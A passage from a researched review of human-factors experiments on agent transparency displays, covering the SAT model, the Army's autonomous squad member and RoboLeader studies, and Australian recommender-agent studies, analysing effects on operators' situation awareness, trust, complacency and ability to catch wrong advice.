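The team made four versions, each containing everything in the one before:

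| Display | What it adds |
|---|---|
| SAT 1 | The robot's goal, location and resources; what it perceives around it; what it takes the squad to be doing; the strongest influence on its reasoning |
| SAT 1+2 | The top motive behind its current actions and plans, such as saving time or resources |
| SAT 1+2+3 | The predicted outcome, including resource use and time to reach the destination |
| SAT 1+2+3+U | How uncertain the robot is about this information |

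(The "strongest influence" in SAT 1 arguably belongs at Level 2.)

According to Bhaskara, red blocks next to the outcome icon show the robot's prediction of its own resource use: one block for low, two for moderate and three for severe. A semi-opaque block marks uncertainty, so one solid block and one semi-opaque block mean that resource use will be at least low and may be moderate.

The map follows the same convention. Each hazard or event has an icon with a shaded area around it. If the robot is unsure where the hazard is, the area becomes larger and semi-opaque, so the soldier knows that it is somewhere nearby. This convention neatly shows probabilities without numbers, but it is less precise, since a semi-opaque block looks the same whether moderate use is likely or barely possible.

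### Sixty people try all four

In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017) tested the new display on 60 participants. Each participant monitored the robot through its display while watching a virtual environment for threats. Everyone used all four versions of the display, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not consistently favour one version.

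The robot reacted when it met an obstacle, and the participants answered SAGAT-style questions about it. The researchers also measured trust, workload, mental processing, the display's usability and participants' confidence in their own awareness.

A year earlier, the team had reported what is very probably the same experiment in Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues' *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (2016). Both papers describe the same four displays, and according to Bhaskara, participants in the 2016 paper also watched for targets while monitoring the robot. Both report the best awareness and trust once the display included predictions, and neither reports a difference in workload.

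*When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), an Army Research Laboratory news release about the later experiment with robot errors, also suggests that some of the papers share an experiment. It calls the later experiment the "third and final" study in the ASM project. If "study" means a single experiment, that count works only if the 2015 papers share one and the 2016 and 2017 papers share another. It therefore makes sense to count the 2016 and 2017 papers once when adding up the evidence for the SAT model.

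Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues give the main results in their 2018 review:

| Measure | Result | Eta squared |
|---|---|---|
| SA Level 1 (what is happening) | No significant difference between displays | Not given |
| SA Level 2 (why the robot is acting) | Better with SAT 1+2+3 than with SAT 1+2 | .061 |
| SA Level 3 (what will happen to it) | Better with SAT 1+2+3 than with SAT 1 or SAT 1+2 | Probably .066 |
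| Trust | Higher with SAT 1+2+3 than with SAT 1 or SAT 1+2 | .097 |
| Workload | No difference between displays | Not given |

The review prints two effect sizes, .061 and .066, in its sentence about SA Level 2 and none in its sentence about SA Level 3. One comparison can't have two effect sizes, so the second number most likely belongs to the SA Level 3 result. Either way, the display accounted for about 6% or 7% of the variance in awareness and about 10% of the variance in trust. The 0.6–0.7 in the critique by Skraaning and colleagues is therefore a misprint. Psychologists conventionally call an eta squared of .06 a medium effect.

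The SA Level 1 result is unsurprising, because all four displays contained the same basic information. It is still useful, since the extra icons could have distracted people from the robot's goal and location, and there is no sign that they did.

Better scores at SA Level 3 are also unsurprising, since SAT 1+2+3 displayed a prediction of what the questions covered. But the scores show that people noticed and understood the icons, which the students in the first experiment seem not to have done.

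SAT 1+2 and SAT 1+2+3 gave the same information about the robot's motive, but people understood its reasons (SA Level 2) better when they could also see the predicted outcome. Perhaps a motive such as "save time" makes more sense beside three red blocks showing what the robot will use up to save it. If so, the SAT and SA levels don't match one to one, because information at SAT Level 3 can improve awareness at SA Level 2.

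It is also possible that the predictions produced most of the effect and the motive icon added little. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report no gain from SAT 1+2 over SAT 1 on any measure. The experiment can't settle this, because the researchers added the levels in a fixed order and never showed predictions without the motive.

Some summaries of the experiment are a little misleading. The reported gains in awareness and trust all came when the display added predictions, but Selkowitz and colleagues write in the 2017 abstract that displays at higher SAT levels brought greater awareness and trust, which suggests a steady increase. Bhaskara attributes the rise in trust in the 2016 paper to the agent's reasoning, but according to that paper's abstract, trust was greater when the display provided predictions in addition to plans and reasons.

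### Uncertainty and workload

Adding uncertainty information (SAT 1+2+3+U) did not improve awareness over SAT 1+2+3, and trust was slightly, but not significantly, lower. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found the same limit across two studies of SAT displays. Trust rose with transparency "only to a degree", and uncertainty did not raise it further.

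Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues say only that people did not need information about the robot's uncertainty for the task they had, which seems right. This does not mean that robots should withhold it. Knowing that a hazard might be anywhere within a wide area is much more valuable to someone deciding whether to send the robot through than to someone who only has to say what the robot is doing.

The workload result favors the model, because the 2014 report predicted that workload would rise with the amount of information. According to the 2017 abstract, participants showed more mental processing with the higher-level displays but did not report a heavier load or find the displays harder to use. They may have taken in more information without feeling the strain. This might not hold for a soldier who is also walking, carrying equipment and listening to a radio.

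### Watching without commanding

In these experiments the participants watched the robot and answered questions. They could not stop it, change its route or overrule it, although the 2018 review calls them the robot's "human teammates". Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues planned to add controls that would let people change the robot's priorities.

As a result, the experiments cover only the first part of the path that Chen and colleagues laid out in 2014, from the display to understanding and trust, and not the decision to use or override the agent. The robot gave no advice, so there are no counts of proper use or proper rejection. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues write that people could use the added information "effectively", based on evidence that they answered questions better.

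People who have to act may also use a display differently. Boyce and colleagues cite a study of soldiers on foot by Oron-Gilad and colleagues, in which video game experience was related to performance on an active task but not on a passive one. Skill at handling a screen may matter little when the task is passive.

The participants in the first experiment were students, mostly from fields such as engineering, business and the arts. Neither the 2017 abstract nor the 2018 review identifies the 60 people in the second as soldiers. Students are probably good enough for testing whether people can read the icons. They are a worse guide to how much an infantry squad would trust the robot, because they are not in danger if it makes a mistake.

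### When the robot makes mistakes

*Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020) examined whether a transparent display still helps when the robot is unreliable, a question the earlier experiments had left open. According to the Army Research Laboratory, most previous research on human-agent teams had used agents that never made mistakes.

Participants again looked out for targets while watching a simulated squad and its robot cross a training course. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misunderstood what was happening and did the wrong thing. Wright and colleagues varied the robot's reliability and its transparency, and every participant saw all four combinations.

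This experiment compared a narrower range of transparency than the earlier ones. In every condition, the display showed the robot's actions, the reasons for them and the expected outcome, which covered all three SAT levels. In some conditions, it also showed the underlying logic of the robot's decisions. The experiment therefore tested whether a deeper explanation at SAT Level 2 adds anything to a display that is already fairly complete.

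Neither the robot's transparency nor its reliability affected target detection, workload or situation awareness. But people trusted the unreliable robot less and rated it less intelligent, likable, safe and animate (lifelike).

After seeing the robot make one error, people rated its reliability lower and expected more trouble in future, even if it made no further mistakes. Their ratings rose slowly as the robot performed well, but they remained less confident in their own judgement of it for the rest of the trials. Explaining the robot's reasoning did not prevent this.

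(The laboratory's account compares people who witnessed an error with people who "never" did. This is puzzling, since Wright and colleagues describe an experiment in which everyone saw both kinds of robot. The comparison may be between ratings of the two robots, or with people who had not yet seen a mistake.)

A lasting loss of trust sounds like a human weakness that a better display ought to correct, but it may be quite reasonable. Suppose an observer starts with no idea how reliable the robot is and learns only by watching. A simple rule for estimating its reliability, which goes back to the mathematician Laplace, is:

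$$\text{estimated reliability} = \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

Here *n* is the number of events the observer has seen and *s* is the number the robot handled correctly. After five events, an observer who has seen one error should estimate the robot's reliability at 5/7, or about 71%, and one who has seen none should estimate it at 6/7, or about 86%. If the robot makes no more mistakes, the estimates after 20 events are about 91% and 95%. The gap narrows slowly and does not quite close, much as in the experiment.

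The same reasoning can explain the lower confidence. After five events, the observer who saw an error is less certain how reliable the robot is, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, compared with 12 for the other observer. After 20 events, the figures are about 6 and 4. So people who had seen a mistake had good reason to give lower ratings and to be less sure of them. Whether they lowered their ratings by the right amount depends on how often the robot actually failed.

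The rule treats every event as equally informative, but an explanation should make some events more informative than others. If the display shows that the robot took cover because it misclassified a shout as a warning, the observer can doubt how it interprets sounds without doubting its driving, which Lee and See call specificity.

Extra transparency raised trust in the robot, but only for collecting and filtering information. Wright suggests that detailed explanations may offset some of the effects of unreliable automation for specific tasks, and that researchers still need to find out which tasks. Looking back in 2021, Chen also noted that an agent's reliability may affect trust more than its transparency does.

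Experimenters need to let participants reject the robot's decisions to test whether an explanation helps a squad leader recognize a particular mistaken decision before the robot moves, because ratings of the robot cannot show this.

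## Experiments with agents that recommend plans and routes

In the ASM experiments, participants could only watch the robot and answer questions about it. In two other lines of Army-led research, participants had decisions to make. In one, an agent proposed plans for a group of unmanned vehicles, and in the other, an agent called RoboLeader proposed detours for a convoy. Both agents were often wrong, so the researchers could count how many mistakes participants caught.

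### Plan A or Plan B

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) used the kind of task that IMPACT was meant for. ("UxV" stands for unmanned vehicles of any type.) For each mission, the agent offered Plan A as its first choice and Plan B as a backup. The participant sometimes had information that the agent had not taken into account, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence, which could make Plan B better.

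Suppose the agent has to inspect a suspicious boat. Its Plan A sends the fastest vehicle, which is noisy, and Plan B sends a slower, quiet one. If the commander has just said the boat's crew must not notice the inspection, the participant should choose Plan B. Choosing A when it is better is called proper use, and choosing B when it is better is called proper rejection. With only two plans, a participant who overrides bad advice can't then choose another wrong plan, so one of the five outcomes in the 2014 decision table can't occur.

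Participants used three displays. The first showed the plans (SAT Level 1), the second added the agent's reasoning (Level 2), and the third added Level 3 information, including uncertainty. Each participant completed eight missions with each display. Plan A was the wrong choice in three of the eight, so someone who always chose it would have been right 62.5% of the time.

Adding the reasoning raised proper use from 76% to 87%, and adding Level 3 raised it only to 89%. Plan A was right in five missions per display, so adding the reasoning produced about one more good decision for every two participants, and adding Level 3 produced one more for every ten.

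Most of the gain in proper use therefore came with Level 2. Level 3 may still be more useful than this result suggests, for two reasons. Once people accept 87% of good plans, there is little room left for improvement. Proper use also excludes the three missions in which Plan A was wrong, so a participant who approved Plan A every time without reading anything would score 100%. Forecasts and uncertainty information might help most in those missions, by showing that a plan is less reliable than it looks.

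Mercado and colleagues found that neither workload nor response time rose with transparency, although the 2014 Army report had predicted that workload would rise.

The effect on trust is harder to interpret. According to Bhaskara, participants' trust in the Plan A experiment increased only with the third display, which included uncertainty. But that display added all the Level 3 information at once, so the increase can't be credited to uncertainty alone. In the second ASM experiment, trust increased with the display of predicted outcomes, and adding uncertainty did not increase it further.

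### Forecasts and uncertainty, one at a time

A follow-up experiment separated projected outcomes from uncertainty. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), participants defended a base with a mixed team of unmanned vehicles, again with an agent's help. All the displays showed the agent's plans and reasoning. One also showed projected outcomes, and another added both projected outcomes and uncertainty.

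Participants performed best with both but took longer to respond. So Level 3 information can improve decisions even when people already have the agent's reasons. This was unexpected given the two-point gain in the earlier experiment. Every display included reasoning, so the follow-up didn't test how much Level 2 contributes.

Whether the slower responses matter depends on the job. Taking a few extra seconds to check an uncertain plan may be worthwhile if a vehicle needs ten minutes to reach its target, but a slightly worse plan chosen sooner may be better if an intruder is already at the fence. A designer who wants both speed and accuracy could show uncertainty only when it is large enough to affect the choice between plans, although these experiments did not test that.

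People may also dislike information that helps them. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, report that transparency improved performance, usability and trust, but warn that showing uncertainty could reduce usability and trust. Bhaskara likewise reports that showing uncertainty lowered usability ratings in a 2016 paper by Stowers and colleagues. In the Plan A experiment, however, usability ratings rose with the display that included uncertainty. Differences in how the designers depicted uncertainty may partly explain this disagreement.

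Either way, a design team that judged its displays by satisfaction surveys alone might remove the uncertainty and end up with worse decisions.

### Detours for a convoy

RoboLeader was an Army research agent for managing a team of robots. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments that used it to study complacency, the tendency to go along with automation without checking it. Each participant supervised a convoy of three vehicles: a manned vehicle they occupied, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle.

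The convoy followed a planned route through a simulated town. Icons on the map marked possible hazards such as fog, traffic or a roadside bomb. As the convoy approached one, RoboLeader recommended a detour, and the participant had to accept it or stay on the planned route. Each participant completed three missions of about half an hour, with four right and two wrong recommendations in each.

Participants could catch RoboLeader's wrong recommendations by reading headquarters' updates on whether a hazard on the map was real or had cleared. For example, if fog had lifted, the convoy no longer needed a detour, even if RoboLeader recommended one. But a message from headquarters or RoboLeader arrived about every 30 seconds, and some from headquarters were for other units. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions about the situation.

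In the first experiment, 60 people, with an average age of 21, completed the task, 20 with each of three displays. (Three other recruits fell asleep and the researchers dismissed them, a small reminder of what supervising automation can be like.)

- With the first display, RoboLeader recommended a detour but gave no reason.
- With the second, it also named the hazard, such as a potential roadside bomb.
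- With the third, it also gave the age of its information, such as one hour.

Wright and colleagues treat all of this extra information as SAT Level 2, and none of the displays included a projected outcome. The second display therefore adds Level 2 information to the bare recommendation in the first, much as in the Plan A experiment, and the third adds more Level 2 information.

### A reason helps people say no

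The stated reason made a large difference to how often people accepted wrong advice:

| Average per participant, first experiment | No reason | Reason | Reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted (out of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right advice rejected (out of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions (out of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |

People who saw a reason accepted about 19% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 54% among people who did not (p = .001). They also rejected correct recommendations slightly more often, but that difference was not significant.

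Individual results varied widely around the averages. Eight people accepted all six wrong recommendations, and six of those people had the display with no reason. Seventeen people accepted none, and 15 of them had one of the two displays with reasons.

The reason added no new facts about the road, since every participant already had the map and the updates from headquarters, which were enough to choose the correct route without RoboLeader. Naming the fog probably helped by showing participants which fact to check. A participant who remembered that headquarters had reported the fog clearing could see the mistake immediately. Without a reason, the participant first had to work out which hazard RoboLeader was reacting to.

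The improvement in total correct decisions was smaller, from 14.1 to 15.7 out of 18, and was not quite statistically significant (p = .053). Still, accepting every recommendation would have produced only 12 correct decisions. People who were given no reasons exceeded that by about two, and those who were given reasons exceeded it by nearly four.

Signal detection theory offers a way to check that people were really telling good advice from bad, and had not just become readier to reject everything. The measure is called *d′* ("d-prime"):

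$$d' = z(\text{share of wrong advice rejected}) - z(\text{share of right advice rejected})$$

The function *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who rejects right and wrong advice equally often has a *d′* of zero, whatever that rate is. Wright and colleagues calculated *d′* for spotting threats but not for the route decisions. Calculating it for the route decisions from the group averages in the table gives roughly 1.4 with no reason, 2.2 with a reason, and 1.7 with a reason and its age. These figures are rough because they ignore differences between individuals, but they suggest that the reason helped people tell good recommendations from bad ones.

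### Was it complacency?

Wright and colleagues count each time a participant accepted a wrong recommendation as a sign of complacent behaviour. In this experiment, however, they told participants that the alternative route was at least as safe as the original, and participants knew nothing else about it.

Under those conditions, accepting a detour as a precaution is fairly reasonable. A detour taken after the hazard has cleared is unnecessary but should not put the convoy in more danger, whereas staying on the planned route could be disastrous if the participant has misread the message from headquarters and the bomb is still there. A careful person who was unsure about the message might therefore accept the detour, and the experimenters would count this as complacency.

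The main result still holds, because all three groups received the same assurance and the group with reasons rejected more wrong advice. The reasons may have made them confident enough in their reading of the situation to refuse. But the 54% in the group without reasons probably reflects some caution as well as inattention.

Decision times are inconclusive. Wright and colleagues suggest that a quick decision can mean that someone has not thought enough or that the task has become easier. A slow one can mean careful thought or confusion. People took an average of 7.5 seconds to decide when the agent gave a reason and 7.6 seconds when it did not. The simulation paused after they acknowledged a recommendation and resumed once they chose, so taking longer had no consequences, as it would for a convoy driving towards a possible bomb.

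### The age of the report

The results for the third display suggest that more transparency is not always better. People who also saw the age of RoboLeader's information accepted 2.65 wrong recommendations out of six, significantly more than the 1.14 in the group that saw only the reason (p = .016), so most of the benefit of showing the reason was lost. They also made fewer correct decisions in total (14.7 versus 15.7), but this difference was not significant.

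A squad leader or convoy commander should doubt a six-hour-old fog warning more than a one-hour-old one. But Wright and colleagues told participants only what the number for a report's age meant, not how to use it. One participant might treat a one-hour-old report as fresh and accept the detour, even though a later message from headquarters had cancelled the warning. Another might see an old report of a bomb and wonder whether age matters in that case.

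The experiment shows that *unexplained* information of this kind can hurt, which is a narrower finding than that people had too much information. The display added only a few characters to a short message. A longer version, such as "this warning is older than the latest update from headquarters", might have worked better.

The researchers explain what went wrong in more than one way. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) used eye movements as well as responses and concluded that people with no explanation were probably complacent, while those with the most information were more likely overwhelmed. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) say that the ambiguous information increased effort and led to more complacent behaviour.

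The workload ratings in the full report on the first experiment give these accounts little support. Effort ratings were almost the same with the age of the information (72) as without it (71). People who saw the age reported less time pressure (46 compared with 62) and less frustration (34 compared with 49). They may have been overwhelmed without noticing, but it is at least as plausible that they relaxed because the extra detail made RoboLeader look thorough.

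Several of these papers appear to report the same experiments. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* describes the same convoy task, with limited information about the surroundings and an agent that is right 66% of the time, so it almost certainly reports the first experiment. The eye-movement and workload papers probably also draw on the two experiments in the full report. The evidence that extra information within Level 2 can be harmful therefore comes mainly from a comparison of two groups of 20 people.

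Whether the age of a report belongs at Level 2 is also debatable. Wright and colleagues say that it conveyed no uncertainty, but they refer to "uncertainty information" when they compare their two experiments. An old report is a reason to be less sure of a recommendation, and the 2014 Army report puts uncertainty and the agent's limitations at Level 3. If the age of a report belongs there, the experiment shows harm from displaying only part of the Level 3 information, without the forecast it should qualify. Either way, knowing which levels a display includes is not enough to predict whether the display will help.

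### Better decisions without better awareness

Under the SAT model, an agent's reasons should improve SA Level 2, the operator's understanding of what is going on. The RoboLeader experiments tested this with questions from headquarters during each mission, six for each SA level. Bhaskara counts only one of five transparency studies, the one with the ASM robot, as having measured situation awareness, but the full RoboLeader report also includes situation awareness results.

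In the first experiment, average scores for understanding did not differ significantly between the displays that gave no reason (11.4), a reason (13.2), and a reason with the age of the information (11.2). SA Level 1, awareness of the surroundings, was highest in the group that saw the age of the information, and SA Level 3 scores rose across the three displays. The group that made the best decisions therefore did not have the best overall awareness.

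Wright and colleagues suggest that people who saw the age of the information paid more attention to their surroundings because they neglected the route decisions. That would explain both their higher SA Level 1 scores and their lower accuracy. It also shows why situation awareness is a poor substitute for performance when testing a display, since an operator can know a lot about their surroundings and still approve an unnecessary detour.

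The stated reason may have improved decisions more directly. A participant could reject the detour just by remembering that the fog had cleared, without understanding the rest of the situation any better.

The trust scores fit the model better. On a scale from 12 to 84, average trust was 58.6 with no reason, 54.4 with a reason and 61.6 with a reason and its age. The group that saw only the reason caught the most mistakes and trusted RoboLeader the least. Since RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, this is the kind of drop in trust predicted in the 2014 report for a clearer display. However, only the difference between the two groups that saw a reason was significant, and Wright and colleagues had predicted that trust would be highest in the group that saw only the reason.

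Usability ratings followed the same pattern, and here the group that saw reasons rated the system significantly lower than either of the other groups did. A buyer who chose the display that users liked best would probably have rejected the one that helped most.

### When people know both roads

In the second experiment, another 60 people did the same task but could also see hazards on the proposed detour. The planned route had one hazard icon and the alternative had two. When RoboLeader gave reasons, it now listed all the hazards and how heavily it weighed each, for example a potential roadside bomb (high), a potential sniper (medium) and dense fog (low). The third display again added the age of each report.

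| Average per participant, second experiment | No reason | Reasons | Reasons and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted (out of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right advice rejected (out of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Correct decisions (out of 18) | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |

This time the display made no significant difference to any of these results. People accepted little wrong advice even when RoboLeader gave no reason. Knowing the alternative route seems at first to protect people from complacency as well as an explanation does. Wright and colleagues at one point call the drop from 3.25 to about 1 "strong evidence" that it does.

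But people also rejected far more *correct* advice, nearly a third of it in the first two groups. The total number of correct decisions did not rise, and it was significantly lower than in the first experiment for the groups that saw reasons but not how old they were. For people who saw no reason, the rough *d′* is about 1.5, compared with 1.4 in the first experiment. They had become more willing to reject recommendations in general, with little sign that they were better at telling good ones from bad.

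Wright and colleagues acknowledge in their later discussion that the low number of wrong acceptances is not very informative on its own. They suggest that the map made people more likely to reject the detour. Two hazard icons on the detour and one on the planned route look like two reasons to refuse and one to accept, even if the single hazard is a bomb and one of the two is fog. The weights in RoboLeader's messages should have corrected that impression, but showing them barely changed the number of mistaken rejections.

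This matters to display designers because everything else on the screen is also information about an agent's recommendation, and a simple count of icons may influence people more than an explanation does. It also means that the two experiments don't cleanly compare low and high information, because people in the first knew nothing about the detour except that it was said to be safe enough, while people in the second had information that discouraged them from taking it.

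People needed time to take in the longer explanations. Those who saw reasons took an average of 12.5 seconds to decide, compared with 7.5 seconds in the first experiment. This included time to study the fuller map, and people who saw that map without reasons took about 11 seconds. Workload ratings did not rise with more reasoning in either experiment.

The second experiment found no effect, but it could easily have missed a modest benefit from the agent's reasons. The researchers chose group sizes that gave them an estimated 83% chance of detecting a fairly large difference.

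### People who are prone to complacency

Wright and colleagues also asked whether explanations help some people more than others. Before the task, participants filled in a questionnaire meant to measure their potential for complacency by asking about their attitudes to automation. The researchers then split each experiment's participants into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half.

In the first experiment, this made no difference to how many wrong recommendations people rejected. In the second, people in the lower half rejected more of them overall (p = .008). The two halves did about equally well when RoboLeader gave no reasons, but the lower half did better when it gave reasons, and better still when it also showed how old the reasons were.

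The test of whether the display's effect depended on a person's complacency score was not significant, so the experiment does not establish that explanations work only for people who are not prone to complacency. One comparison can reach significance while another misses it even if the underlying difference is the same. The groups were also very uneven, with only five lower-scoring people among the 20 who saw reasons but not the age of those reasons.

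The questionnaire may not have measured complacency well either. Scores could range from 16 to 80, but nobody in the second experiment scored above 47, so even the "high" group was below the midpoint. People with higher scores also rejected more correct advice and gave RoboLeader lower ratings for trust and usability, which is the opposite of what someone who trusts automation too much should do. They may have found the task harder, in which case their scores would predict mistakes of both kinds.

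In the second experiment, people with a smaller working memory, measured by how many letters they could remember while judging sentences, accepted more wrong advice. This is consistent with the task, which required operators to remember an update from headquarters until RoboLeader made its recommendation. A display could reduce this burden by showing the latest update next to the reason for the detour, so that the operator can compare them without remembering either.

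## Tests of the levels by other laboratories

Researchers outside the US Army have tested displays that use the SAT levels, or similar displays, with unmanned vehicles, a helicopter cockpit, a talking robot and ships. Displays that gave more information often helped people accept good advice and sometimes helped them understand the agent, but they were much less helpful for catching bad advice.

### The Australian vehicle task

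Many of these experiments come from Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia, which works with Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. The group's task resembles the one in the Plan A experiment by Mercado and colleagues. An agent called the Recommender proposes one of two unmanned vehicles as Plan A and offers the other as Plan B.

Participants can work out the right answer themselves. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, and lower scores are better. Each mission gives these three capabilities different weights, and the right vehicle scores best on capabilities that carry more than half the total weight. Symbols on the map mark storms and other factors that change a score.

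Suppose travel time has a weight of 80%. An aircraft needs 20 minutes to reach the search area and a boat needs 25, but a storm on the aircraft's path adds 14 minutes. The boat is the right choice because the aircraft will take 34 minutes. If the Recommender doesn't account for the storm, it will wrongly propose the aircraft.

In most of the group's experiments, the simpler display shows only how heavily the Recommender weights each capability, which the researchers treat as roughly SAT Level 1. The fuller display, which they equate with all three levels, also marks the better vehicle on each capability and shows the scores as bars. Symbols above each bar show which factors went into the score and how much each added or subtracted. In the example, the aircraft's bar would read 20 and have no storm symbol, so a participant who compared it with the map could spot the mistake.

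The early results were mixed. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) let participants check a similar agent's advice with a calculator, but charged them for using it. People with the more transparent display checked less, and their decisions were correct no more often. They saved time because, unlike people with the less transparent display, they didn't slow down when more money was at stake.

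Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit, which is fair as long as accuracy doesn't fall, and it didn't in their study. But a calculator gives an answer that doesn't depend on the agent, while a transparent display shows the agent's own working, including any mistakes.

Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) ran another experiment. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, greater transparency made its participants more likely to agree with the agent, less likely to reject wrong advice and worse at telling right advice from wrong. Chen's warning about Level 3 information and overtrust is based on the same experiment. In their 2022 review, however, van de Merwe and colleagues describe what seems to be this experiment and report that transparency improved decisions. Both accounts could be right if showing the agent's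 reasons improved decisions and adding its projections made them worse.

### More agreement, but no more mistakes caught

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had 131 students each complete 200 missions, half with the simpler display and half with the fuller one. The Recommender was right 75% of the time.

With the fuller display, students accepted more of the right advice, by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, but did not reject more of the wrong advice. They also decided faster, reported a lower workload and rated the system higher for trust and usability.

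Overall, they did get better at telling right advice from wrong, since their *d′* rose by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. They also became readier to agree with whatever the Recommender proposed. Signal detection theory has a separate measure for this, the criterion *c*:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{share of right advice accepted}) + z(\text{share of wrong advice accepted})\right]$$

A negative *c* means that a person leans towards agreeing with advice. A person's *d′* can improve while their *c* becomes more negative if they accept more correct advice but still accept the same wrong advice.

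*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports figures that show how this can affect decisions. In the first of its two experiments, 73 students worked with a Recommender that was right 80% of the time. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates calculated from the first two, and they ignore differences between individuals.

| Average, first experiment | Simpler display | Fuller display |
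|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 88% | 92% |
| Criterion *c* | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| Wrong advice rejected (estimate) | 72% | 67% |
| Correct decisions overall (estimate) | 85% | 87% |

Participants rejected less wrong advice with the fuller display, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, they would accept about three more good plans and one more bad plan in every 100 missions with the fuller display. That makes the fuller display better overall unless accepting a bad plan does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

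Tatasciore and colleagues also pooled the results of six of the group's experiments, including these two. On average, the fuller display led people to accept more correct advice and better distinguish correct from incorrect advice, but it did not lead them to reject more incorrect advice. It also made them faster, lowered their workload, and raised trust and usability.

This is nearly the reverse of the first RoboLeader experiment, in which a short reason helped people reject wrong detours but had little effect on how many right ones they accepted. The difference may be because RoboLeader gave people a single fact to check, such as fog, while students using the Recommender had to notice that a symbol was missing from a graph or a number was wrong, and then decide whether it mattered. The researchers also included harmless errors in some correct recommendations so that students would not choose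 Plan B as soon as they saw any mistake.

The fuller display also outlines the bar of the supposedly better vehicle in green, so a student can count the green outlines and agree without checking the numbers. A display with the same scores but no green outlines would show whether the outlines encourage people to agree too readily. Daronnat and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, compared explanations based on the SAT levels and found that descriptive ones had a more positive effect on participants than prescriptive ones.

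### Practice, and letting people choose

The second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues suggests that people need practice to benefit from a transparent display. Each of 88 students completed three blocks of 50 missions in varying order, one with each of the two displays and one in which they could choose between them. In the students' first block, the display made no difference to accuracy or speed. In their last block, those with the fuller display were better at telling right advice from wrong (by 0.6 standard deviations) and decided faster (by about 0.7).

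These comparisons were between fairly small groups, and by their last block, the students had also seen the other versions. Still, many experiments on transparency last only an hour or two, so they may underestimate how much a display would help someone who used it every day.

Students could choose whether to see the extra information, an option that might help avoid overloading them. The researchers expected that someone who had asked for the information would read it more carefully. Students asked for it on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, even though there was no penalty for asking. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 students never asked for it, and 12 asked for it every time.

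In the first experiment, students chose the fuller display more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money (40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones). Being able to choose did not make their decisions more accurate in either experiment than having the same display throughout.

Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people could choose whether to see more information, and did so on 68% of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through all of it, with similar accuracy. Letting people choose may therefore save time compared with making them read everything.

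### Does Level 3 add anything?

Comparing SAT Level 1 with all three levels can't separate the effect of Level 2 from that of Level 3. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, came closer to testing Level 3 separately. They gave each of 193 people one of two displays, which they equated with SAT 1+2 and SAT 1+2+3. They also varied the reliability of the automated adviser, the Recommender, so that it gave both the right plan and accurate information on either 65% or 90% of missions.

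Participants had to choose a plan and say whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Accepting a right plan therefore counted as a success only if they had also judged the information correctly.

| Average | SAT 1+2 | SAT 1+2+3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right plan accepted and information judged correctly | 88% | 94% |
| Time to reach a correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 53.0 |
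| Usability (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 64.8 |

The SAT 1+2+3 display helped most with the less reliable agent. With SAT 1+2, people with the less reliable agent used its good advice much less than people with the more reliable agent did, by about one standard deviation. With SAT 1+2+3, the difference was not significant. Showing the agent's calculations apparently lets people accept a good plan from an agent that often makes mistakes.

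The fuller display did not help people catch the more reliable agent's rare mistakes. People using it rejected 65% of that agent's wrong plans, about the same as the 67% rejected by people using SAT 1+2. With the less reliable agent, people using the fuller display rejected 76%. They probably checked the more reliable agent less because checking seldom turned up a mistake, which is another case of the automation conundrum.

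Trust depended on the agent's reliability (3.1 out of 5 for the better agent and 2.3 for the worse one) and not on the display. Participants learned after every mission whether the Recommender had been right, so they hardly needed the display to judge its reliability.

It is doubtful that this experiment tested Level 3. The SAT 1+2 display already projected how each vehicle would perform, by showing its final score after storms and other factors. The fuller display added the calculation behind that score, which looks more like the agent's reasoning. Gegoff and colleagues say only that the displays "broadly" correspond to the levels. Their results may be better evidence for a detailed Level 2 than for Level 3.

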